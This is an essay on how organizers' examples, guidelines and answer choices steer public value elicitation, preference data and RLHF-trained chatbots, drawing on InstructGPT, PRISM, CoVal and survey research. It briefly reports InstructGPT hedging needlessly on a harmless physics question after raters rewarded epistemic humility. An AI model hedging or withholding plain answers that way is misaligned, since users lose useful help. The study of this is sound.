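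Comments about values usually fall between known facts and invented quantities. The label for "It should never lie to me" is fairly clear, but "It should know its place" could be about obedience, modesty or keeping out of personal matters, so the examples in the prompt probably influence its label more.

### Seeds for synthetic data

Organizers can also ask a model to write new material, such as test prompts, draft principles or imitation survey answers, and they often include a few seed examples. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025) gives a typical prompt, which contains some labeled movie reviews and the instruction to "generate samples according to these examples".

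Seed examples help with format and quality but limit variety, because the model imitates them. According to *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model can imitate the patterns in three to five examples, which often makes its output better suited to the task but risks repeating those patterns. Zhao and colleagues found an extreme case of this repetition when a small version of GPT-3 answered factual questions after seeing four examples. Half of its answers (50.2%) repeated an answer from the examples, though repeating one was correct only 24.7% of the time.

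People's ideas tend to be more varied without examples, but a model also tends to repeat itself when it repeatedly gets the same instruction without examples. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) considers asking for several items in one prompt, which has increased variety in paraphrasing. *MetaSynth* (2025) includes a baseline that gave the model five random real documents as examples and told it to make each new document different from the previous ones.

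None of this work measures how much seeds narrow a set of principles or survey answers. The likely problem is that the model copies the seeds' mix of topics. For example, an organizer who wants 200 imitation answers about chatbots might seed the model with five real ones, three of them about privacy. If the model keeps that proportion, 120 answers will be about privacy, and a reader may mistake this for a finding about public opinion.

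Seeds can also influence later studies. Huang, Bie and colleagues started with a small set of questions written by people and had DeepSeek-R1 generate more by "mimicking the structural and topical patterns of the seeds". People then checked and filtered the results. Jhang later took 30 of the 50 questions in the main anchoring test from this collection, so some of the evidence on anchoring in language models comes from questions that were themselves based on examples.

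### Similar patterns in people and models

GPT-3 copied answers from its prompt much as students copied antennae from sample creatures, but this doesn't show that the causes are the same.

In some cases even the patterns differ. People who know something about a subject still move partway toward an anchor, with an average index of about 0.49 in the research Bose cites. The model Bose tested either ignored the anchor or nearly repeated it, so an average of its two results would look human even though neither result does. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared 22 models' judgments of moral dilemmas with those from a human survey. Most of the models changed their judgments when details of the situation changed, but people and models reacted most strongly to different details. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemma didn't necessarily change its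 judgment when they did.

Models have also been trained on text about the experiments. Bose repeated a famous study of conformity in which the other participants all give an obviously wrong answer. gpt-oss-120B conformed 83% of the time when the prompt named the study, but never when it described an ordinary group task. The model may have been reproducing the result it had learned about, or following what it took to be an instruction. Naming the study barely changed the results for anchoring, so this effect can't explain every similarity between models and people.

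If 50 annotators read the same misleading example, some will misunderstand it, forget it or disagree with it, and their labels will show some of that disagreement. A model that labels 50,000 comments with one prompt gets the same example every time, so it can repeat the same mistake throughout, with no disagreement to alert the organizer.

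## How does steering reach preference data and trained models?

Preference data are much harder to inspect than a constitution because they consist of thousands of choices between answers. If the organizer's examples steered those choices, a model trained on the data learns the effect of the examples along with people's values.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" to a chatbot. One possible answer talks about the strength that faith can bring, and another says that healing takes time. A rater picks one of the two answers and contributes nothing else. The organizer usually chooses the request, which determines which values come up at all, and generates both answers. The organizer may also provide a guideline with worked examples or a rubric.

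### Answers as a closed question

People can only choose among the answers they are shown, so a comparison limits them much as the card in the job survey did. If both answers to the grieving user are secular, a religious rater will probably pick the better-written one. The data will then show the rater's preference about style but not about faith.

Zhang and colleagues tested how often this is likely to happen. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each person 20 everyday requests with four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers prepared one balanced answer and two that expressed opposite values, such as secular and traditional ones. The fourth was an ordinary answer from the language model Llama 3.3 70B. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English,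 nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models' range matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

That percentage may exaggerate the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the ordinary Llama answer, and those are the cases where a typical model's answer suited people best. People also had to choose from a fixed set of prepared answers, so some may have picked a religious answer they would never have asked for.

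The evidence about which answers models offer doesn't depend on which ones people chose. When a model generated four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking one model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether four common methods could teach a model particular values from different sets of answers. All four worked poorly with an existing dataset, even though its answers came from 21 models, and much better with the diverse answers from a single model. The choice of answers can therefore limit what a trained model learns. The experiment doesn't show whether seeing certain answers changes what raters want.

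### OpenAI's labeler instructions

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, is an early case documented in unusual detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each request. The reward model, which predicts people's choices, was trained on about 33,000 requests, four-fifths of them from customers.

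The contractors worked from written instructions, and the researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. The instructions told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when ranking answers for training, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore prefer a dangerous but useful answer in one stage and reject it in the next, even if her own views hadn't changed. The evaluation instructions also gave examples of helpful behavior, such as not assuming that "football" means American football.

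The researchers' views also influenced who became a contractor. Candidates took a test that compared their judgments with the researchers'. The soft cutoff was 75% agreement on rankings and on what counted as sensitive, so the people who read the instructions were already more likely than most to agree with them.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that telling contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, made InstructGPT hedge. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers think contractors may have favored answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to do the same. This is a plausible path from a guideline to a trained model, but they didn't test it by training a second model without the instruction.

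Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its own contractors. A separate group, which had produced no training data and hadn't taken the screening test, liked InstructGPT about as much as those contractors did. This suggests the model wasn't just fitted to individual contractors, but it is weaker evidence about the influence of the instructions, because both groups presumably followed similar ones when they evaluated the model. The researchers acknowledge that they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions.

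In 2022, by contrast, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and didn't select them for agreement on those judgments, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). This removed the guideline's influence on how they understood the two words, but they could still choose only among the answers they saw.

### PRISM and the choice of topic

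PRISM, the dataset whose answers Zhang and colleagues found too uniform, gives participants more freedom than most. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then talked with language models about topics they chose. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good and hid the slider's numbers to avoid anchoring.

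The instructions still influenced what people talked about. Kirk and colleagues asked participants for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. The description of important topics gave work, religion, family and relationships, politics and culture as examples. The subjects most clearly associated with the conversations about important topics were managing relationships, looking for a job, and religion and spirituality, which all resemble those examples. People might have chosen these subjects anyway, since they matter to almost everyone, and no group saw the description without its examples.

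The type of conversation also affected which models people preferred. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where people could talk about anything. Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. An organizer who had asked only for controversial conversations could have reached a different conclusion about what kind of chatbot the public wants than one who had let people choose any subject.

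PRISM's survey also included an example in its open question about how an AI should behave. The question invited people to explain how the AI should adapt to different contexts, such as "professional assistance vs. storytelling". Professionalism was one of the four main themes in the answers, along with factuality, humanness and harmlessness. The example may not have influenced this, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, which analyzes the same answers, quotes a short version of the question without the example and describes the format as a way to express "unprompted preferences".

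### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank four ready-made answers per request, to improve the Model Spec rather than to train a model directly. OpenAI also built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same answers according to the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, humility and fairness. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

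The 80% shows that people and the ranker tend to put the same four answers in a similar order. It doesn't establish that the public approves of the Spec, because OpenAI designed the requests to cover principles in the Spec and generated the answers. The result can't show whether people wanted a fifth answer or cared about something the Spec doesn't mention. Another limit, which OpenAI notes, is that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which could make it agree with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

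OpenAI used the largest disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed new wording and tested whether the wording brought the ranker closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the data and wrote proposals. Unlike the automated method, the researcher noticed, for example, that people would value a chatbot that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. Internal reviewers then adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants never saw the final proposals, so they couldn't object if OpenAI had misread their views.

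In January 2026, a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 of the requests. Participants first ranked the four answers to a request. They then saw six ready-made criteria, rated each from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. This order kept the criteria from influencing the ranking for the same request. But participants worked through as many as 20 requests, so criteria they saw with one request could have affected how they ranked the answers to the next.

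Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria "may anchor responses". These criteria also affect the data directly, because the full dataset includes them alongside the participants' own, even though the introduction describes the criteria as written by the crowd. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so each participant's criterion has only one rating, from the person who wrote it. The scoring formula multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of ratings, so a ready-made criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same average. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four criteria with the highest average ratings. That version may favor participants' criteria instead, since people probably give high ratings to criteria they bothered to write.

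In a second study, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. The answer that scored higher on the criteria won slightly more than 60% of the comparisons, and the result was similar for returning participants and for 297 newcomers who had never seen the criteria. This is some evidence that the criteria had not lastingly changed what the returning participants valued, since a lasting change should have made the criteria better at predicting their choices than the newcomers'. A temporary effect could have worn off before the second study, however.

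Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to compare existing models, not to train one. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) also look beyond choices and aim to learn a constitution from people's reasons and values.

### How training can amplify a small shift

Even a small amount of steering in preference data can have a large effect on the model. Developers commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between two numbers, the rewards r(A) and r(B). This is the Bradley–Terry model:

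P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Solving for the difference gives the reward gap:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters are evenly split, the gap is ln 1, or 0. If the examples in a guideline move the share who prefer A from 50% to 60%, the gap becomes ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

The developer next trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, but penalizes it for moving too far from its original behavior. This is called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Let π₀(y) be the chance that the model gives answer y before this training and π(y) the chance afterward. The training maximizes the average of

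r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where β is the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used an objective of this form. Once the model has reached the optimum, it can't gain by giving A slightly more often and B slightly less often. That is only true if the expression above has the same value for both answers:

r(A) − β ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) = r(B) − β ln(π(B) / π₀(B))

Rearranging this gives the odds of A over B:

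π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

With a penalty of 0.1, a gap of ln 1.5 multiplies the odds by e^(10 × ln 1.5), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, it now gives A in 98% of the cases where it gives one of the two. This amplification comes from the weak penalty. With a penalty of 1, the odds would rise only 1.5-fold and the model would give A 60% of the time, matching the raters.

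The effect of a ten-point shift depends heavily on where raters start. These figures again assume a penalty of 0.1 and a model that originally gave both answers equally often:

| Raters who prefer A, without and with steering | How often the trained model gives A, without and with steering |
|---|---|
| 40% → 50% | 1.7% → 50% |
| 45% → 55% | 12% → 88% |
| 50% → 60% | 50% → 98% |
| 60% → 70% | 98.3% → 99.98% |
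| 80% → 90% | Over 99.99% in both cases |

Steering therefore matters most when people are closely divided, as they often are about politics or religion. When a large majority already prefers A, the model will nearly always give A, regardless of the guideline's examples.

Genuine preferences are amplified in the same way. If 60% of raters prefer A out of conviction, the model also gives A 98% of the time, and the minority's view almost disappears. Removing the organizer's influence from the data wouldn't prevent this.

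The 58-fold increase assumes that the reward model fits the raters' shares exactly and that training continues to the optimum. Neither assumption is realistic, so the figure is not a forecast for any real chatbot. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were each labeled by only one contractor, so the reward model had to learn from patterns across many requests instead of from the share of raters who preferred each answer. Learning this way could dilute the influence of a single odd example, or spread it to requests that no rater saw. Developers may also stop training early or add other goals, as OpenAI did when it mixed in ordinary text to preserve InstructGPT's other abilities.

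### Raters without a settled view

Guesses and firm convictions have the same effect on the reward model. If 80 of 100 raters have no view and split evenly between A and B, and the other 20 choose A because it resembles an example in the guideline, A gets 60 votes. The reward gap is then the same as if 60 raters firmly believed in A and 40 in B.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many ratings are guesses or opinions that people form on the spot. In PRISM, some people rated nearly identical material more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

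Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this person had no real preference about the greeting. Another possible explanation is a contrast effect, with the other answers serving as the examples. PRISM showed each opening answer next to up to three others, so the same greeting could look fine beside dull answers and poor beside a friendlier one.

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, provides clearer evidence that wording matters. Annotators rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The comparison used only three pairs of requests, so the percentage may not hold more generally.

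Purely random rating errors would mostly cancel out across annotators, but in PluriHarms, less consistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Annotators this inconsistent are probably easier to steer, though unstable ratings aren't in themselves evidence of steering.

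### Experiments that follow the effect into training

No published experiment appears to have changed only the worked examples in a guideline, collected preferences between a chatbot's answers, and then compared the trained models. The claim that guideline examples steer a finished chatbot is therefore an inference from separate findings on instruction bias in what annotators write, the influence of instructions on how they judge, and the mathematics of training. Kern and colleagues did study how changes in a task's layout affected trained models, but only for detecting hate speech and without varying the examples. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions affect both the data and the model.

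In the closest experiment, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple computer game in which they drove a delivery vehicle. They lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. Because everyone learned the same scoring, the researchers could change how people judged the routes without changing what they were supposed to value.

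One group learned to judge a route by the points it collected, and another by how far it fell short of the best possible play. Their training included a detailed worked example and practice with feedback. A control group learned neither standard. Although each group had only ten people, both kinds of training shifted choices significantly in the intended direction.

The researchers then trained reward functions on the choices and checked how well a simulated player did with them. Reward functions from raters trained in the best-play standard led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's did. Those from raters trained in the points standard did worse, which the researchers attribute to a technical difficulty in learning rewards from that kind of judgment. Guidance for raters can thus affect what a machine learns, but the experiment tested the whole training program, so the worked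 example may have contributed only part of the effect.

Changing just the question had smaller effects. Each group of nine people saw one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the wording about immediate outcomes changed choices significantly, although both new questions seemed to improve the reward functions. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly moved people toward another. An organizer therefore can't assume that a new wording will have only the effect she intended.

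A game also has a correct score, so the researchers could judge whether a reward function had improved. An experiment on values would have no correct score to check against, just as the survey experiments on opinions had none.

Another part of the study tested whether people carry a standard from one task to another, as an annotator might with the lock-picking example. Participants trained on the delivery game then compared routes in a spaceship game with different rewards. Those who had learned to count points still judged significantly more by points than the control group. But those who had learned the best-play standard didn't shift toward it, perhaps because the calculations had tired them out, or because the control group already judged much that way without training.

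## Can a set of examples be neutral?

If an example steered someone's answer, it steered them away from some other answer. For someone who arrives with a thought about loneliness, that other answer could be her original thought. It's much less clear what it would be for someone who has never considered how a chatbot should behave. Examples might count as neutral if they leave people's existing values undisturbed (accuracy), if they help people form a view without choosing it for them (construction), if they give no side an arbitrary advantage (procedure), or if other reasonable examples would have led to the same result (robustness).

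### Accuracy

Under the accuracy standard, people hold values before anyone asks, and steering is a systematic error in measuring them. *Knowing What You Want* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1980) calls this view an article of faith among researchers, who treat their questions as "neutral tools".

The best argument that a set of examples can be neutral is that unstable answers don't prove that people lack stable values. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error vague questions add to surveys and concluded that this error explained nearly all of the inconsistency in voters' answers. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, found much more stable opinions when they averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue.

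Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, tested this explanation on 475 Americans who answered the same four economic policy questions in 1972 and 1976. The correlation between the two years' answers (1 would be perfect stability) averaged 0.43 for a single question and was 0.61 for all four combined. But the combined correlation was 0.88 among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on every issue and 0.36 among those who didn't know where the candidates stood on any. Vague wording alone should have affected both groups. Freeder and colleagues conclude that only about 20–40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

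Accuracy is therefore a reasonable standard for people with firm convictions, but few people may have firm convictions about a subject as new as chatbots. Averaging people's answers doesn't remove steering either, because if everyone sees the same examples before every question, the examples can push all the answers, and therefore the average, in the same direction.

### Construction

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often form a preference while answering a question. He illustrates this with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they're nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the research on preferences mostly supports the third umpire.

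In one experiment, visitors to a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Both bets had an average gain of nine chips, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the odds when choosing and on the size of the prize when setting a price.

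Preferences about public goods can reverse too. People tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but to put a higher price on the computer, and 41% contradicted themselves in this way. Economists eventually eliminated such reversals in choices between bets, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, and people voting on rules for a chatbot face no such penalties.

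The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no meaningful view on an issue and choose a survey answer almost at random, out of politeness. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue instead that most people have several conflicting considerations and answer from whichever come to mind first. During the Cold War, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73% in a group that were first asked whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made people think about treating both sides equally.

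An example rule can bring a consideration to mind. Without the example, something else would have been on the person's mind, perhaps a news story from that morning, and it would have steered their answer instead.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of unstable answer. They classified 44 cases in PRISM in which someone scored the same reply to the same message very differently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of these cases and had constructed one on the spot in 14. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the participant had in mind.

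An organizer could use the construction standard to excuse any list of examples, because if people form their values while answering, it is hard to say that the list distorted them. Slovic quotes a recommendation that survey designers work less like archaeologists, who uncover what is there, and more like architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", but this doesn't settle what makes the result defensible. Even if people construct their answers, those answers aren't all arbitrary. Zaller and Feldman point out that a person's answers vary around a fairly stable center, so a poll can still measure the balance of people's considerations. An organizer who shows everyone the same examples may shift that balance.

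### Procedure

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that people will continue to hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs, so developers need to find a fair way to choose principles rather than identify the one true moral theory. He says a fair process doesn't give an "arbitrary advantage" to one party. Huang and colleagues adopt this standard for Anthropic's public constitution. They call their method one potential approach to a fair process because every participant could express views and vote on equal terms.

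An advantage of this standard is that it doesn't require knowing what people thought beforehand. People who dislike the result may still accept it if they think the process was fair. But equality among participants doesn't limit the organizer, who isn't a participant and writes the first statements. The organizer also has to decide which parties deserve equal treatment. Gabriel discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. An organizer could ask whether she would accept her list of examples under those conditions. This should expose an obviously lopsided list, but it won't help her notice a view she has never encountered.

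Asking the parties themselves may work better. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI answers about 20 disputed issues. They call an answer neutral if it meets two conditions. No other answer may raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, and among the answers that pass this test, it must have the smallest gap in approval:

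gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

Organizers could use the same method to choose a list of examples. Suppose the two sides give list A approval scores of 80 and 50, list B 66 and 64, and list C 45 and 45. List C has no gap, but both sides prefer B to it, which rules C out. The method then picks B over A because B's gap is 2 points and A's is 30.

In the study, answers that gave each side a paragraph met the standard most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. This is encouraging for organizers who fear that a balanced list will please nobody. But people can approve of a list that steers them, especially if they don't notice what it leaves out.

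### Robustness

Under the robustness standard, an organizer may call a result the public's only if it stays the same when the examples are replaced with other reasonable ones. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) gives a formal version of this standard for choices in general. Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if she never picks y when x is available. If people prefer caution to helpfulness after seeing one list of examples and the opposite after seeing another, the organizer has to report that neither won.

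Two classic wording experiments show how this would work. According to Mystery Pollster's *Ideology as a Diagnostic, Part III*, 46% of Americans in an early test would "forbid" speeches against democracy, while 62% would "not allow" them. More than 35 years later, the figures were 21% and 48%. In the early test, whether a majority wanted a ban depended on the verb, so neither result is robust. In the later test, fewer than half wanted a ban under either wording, so that result is robust. The decline over time is also robust, since it appears with both verbs.

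An organizer can use robustness as a standard without settling whether people hold values before they are asked. If they do, answers that stay the same across different examples are more likely to reflect those values. If people construct their answers when asked, the answers that stay the same at least don't depend on which of the tested lists the organizer used. This makes robustness the most useful of the four standards for deciding what an organizer may claim.

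Its main difficulty is that it can leave important comparisons undecided. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show that researchers can, under certain assumptions, identify the preferences of people who choose consistently however a choice is presented. Extending the result to everyone else takes more assumptions. Suppose 70% of one random group prefer caution after list A, and 55% of another do after list B. If list A never makes anyone less cautious than list B would, then:

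- 55% would choose caution after either list
- 30% would choose helpfulness after either list
- 15% would choose caution after list A and helpfulness after list B

Among the 85% who are consistent, 65% prefer caution (55/85). The organizer can't assume the other 15% lean the same way, because some of them may have no view. She can report that a majority chose caution after both lists, but not that 70% of the public wants caution.

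Someone also has to decide which lists of examples are reasonable. If every list leaves out companionship, a result can hold across all of them and still omit something people care about. Vague principles are also more likely to hold across lists, since people will favor an AI that is "good" after seeing almost any list.

### A balanced list or a blank page

Organizers who want to be neutral often either balance their examples or show none. Anthropic's team tried for balance across several types of statement in 2023, but political balance usually means balance between left and right. An organizer who writes five left-wing and five right-wing seeds has already decided that the left-right division is the one that matters. A participant who mainly wants to know how a chatbot should treat a grieving person has to raise the subject herself. Adding five moderate seeds wouldn't help, because moderate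 views are a political position too, as *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Freeder and colleagues found that many Americans don't know which policies count as left or right, so a list balanced between left and right may use a division that they don't. They could even start using it because of the list. According to Zaller and Feldman, people who are prompted to think about their ideology just before a political question rely on it more in their answers. A balanced list could therefore make participants look more divided than they were.

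Stray and colleagues avoid a single left–right scale by sorting people separately on each issue. But they chose the 20 issues and, for each, one "canonical question" to define the sides. On abortion, the sides were people who wanted it legal in all or most cases and people who wanted it illegal in all or most cases. Someone who cares more about support for parents than about the law still ends up on one of those sides.

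Giving no examples avoids these choices but favors articulate people. Zaller and Feldman note that people who follow politics closely, or care a lot about an issue, have more relevant thoughts ready when someone asks. Others may have values that matter just as much to them but not have the words ready. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favors whichever side is already stronger, and withholding examples can have that effect. Participants in Anthropic's pilots also submitted confused and off-topic proposals when they had no examples.

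A plain question can also be a poor way to elicit some values. Satterfield (2001, *In Search of Value Literacy*) argues that direct, unemotional questions are poorly suited to ethical views about the environment. The study found that stories and images helped people express a broader range of values.

The four standards lead to different verdicts on these two designs. By the standard of accuracy, the blank page is better for people with firm views, though they may forget some of them. By the standard of construction, the better design is whichever helps people think more carefully, which could be a list with good arguments on several sides. Both designs are flawed by the standard of procedure, since the list gives an advantage to people who think in terms of left and right, and the blank page to people who write easily. An organizer can apply the standard of robustness without choosing between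 the designs, by giving each one to a random group and having more confidence in the values that both groups support.

### If every question frames something

One set of examples can be less biased than another, even if neither is completely neutral. Fisher and colleagues agree that complete political neutrality is impossible, but they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. Differences between sets of examples can therefore matter even if, as someone might object, every question frames its subject. Even the phrase "rules for a chatbot" suggests that chatbots need rules.

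Framings differ in how much they change answers. The question about American reporters nearly doubled support for admitting communist ones, but *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) tested different framings in four issue areas and found that support changed in only two. If an organizer knows that one list shifts answers by 30 points and another by two points, the fact that all lists have some effect doesn't justify using the first.

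However, such comparisons measure only how far apart two lists are, not how far either is from neutral. Two lists that both treat AI mainly as a danger could produce identical answers and share the same bias. The comparison is therefore more informative when people who disagree about the subject write the lists.

### What organizers would have to report

| Standard | What the organizer should report |
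|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often people gave the same answer when asked again, and whether examples changed the answers of people with stable views |
| Construction | Everything people saw before answering, in order, and how many had no view beforehand |
| Procedure | Who chose the examples and why, which groups they tried to treat equally, and whether members of those groups thought the list was fair |
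| Robustness | Every set of examples tried, the results for each, and which conclusions changed |

Huang and colleagues come closest to meeting the standard of procedure. They print their seeds, call the choice of seeds subjective and list their main decisions at each stage. An organizer can write such an account after the exercise.

Organizers have to plan to collect the data needed to test accuracy and robustness. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that testing stability over time requires repeating questions in separate sessions, while testing the effect of wording requires asking equivalent questions in different words. Most widely used preference datasets include neither repeated nor reworded questions. Repeating every question would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be informative.

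## How can organizers measure and reduce the steering?

An organizer can measure steering by running the same exercise with different examples. Suppose she wants the public's rules for a chatbot. She randomly assigns people to see no seeds, seed set A or seed set B. The two sets are identical except that A has a rule about privacy where B has one about loneliness. Everyone gets the same question and writes at least one rule. People who don't know which group a rule came from then sort the rules by theme, using a list of themes she fixed in advance.

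Comparing groups A and B isolates the effect of the seeds' content, because both groups have seen what a rule looks like. Comparing them with the group without seeds shows how much the seeds help with format. To measure endorsement as well, the organizer can have all three groups vote on the same list of new statements afterward.

It matters that every participant writes a statement, because seeds may affect who chooses to write. In the conversations that *It Takes Three to Converse* covers, only 15.8% of participants wrote one. If set A discouraged people who care about companionship from writing, companionship would seem less popular even though nobody had changed their mind.

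### How many people a test needs

Suppose 20% of people propose a rule about privacy without the privacy seed, and the organizer wants to be able to detect a rise to 30%. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people per group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size (its power). With shares of 0.2 and 0.3, n is 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 people per group. To compare all three groups with each other and keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the organizer needs about 390 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 30%.

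These numbers apply when participants don't affect each other, as when each person reads the seeds alone and writes before seeing anyone else's rules. In a wiki survey, someone who saw set A may write about privacy, and everyone who votes on her rule then has privacy in mind too. If people from all three groups shared one list, the group without seeds would also see ideas that the seeds had prompted. The organizer therefore has to randomize whole conversations, so that everyone in a conversation starts from the same seeds.

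People in the same conversation also tend to resemble each other in what they write, so each additional person adds less information. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that lies between conversations and not between people within them. With m people in each conversation, the organizer has to multiply the number of people by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 people per conversation and a correlation of 0.02, the result is 2.98. The 290 people become about 864, or nine conversations per group. Other assumptions lead to these requirements for detecting the same rise from 20% to 30%:

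| People per conversation | Intraclass correlation | Conversations per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 12 | 600 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 9 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 7 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6 | 600 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 18 | 1,800 |

Larger conversations are a poor substitute for more conversations. With ten times as many people in each, the organizer needs only two fewer conversations per group. The formula also slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few conversations, so adding one or two per group would be sensible.

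The 0.02 is an assumption. Gelauff accounts for the same problem by resampling whole conversations to calculate margins of error, but doesn't report an intraclass correlation. An organizer could estimate one from several past conversations on the same question.

With 1,002 participants, Anthropic's project could have run a rough test of two seed sets, using five conversations of 100 people for each. With a correlation of 0.02 between people in the same conversation, the test could have reliably detected a rise from 20% to about 34%, but not a smaller one.

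### Running the same history eight times

A good model for such a test is a music experiment that Salganik, who later helped create All Our Ideas, published with Dodds and Watts in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, who could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. Everyone else also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song.

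The researchers randomly assigned the people who saw download counts to one of eight "worlds". Each world started with zero downloads and counted only its own participants' downloads, so the same process could run eight times independently.

In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than when people chose independently. A song's share of the downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the differences between worlds were both larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

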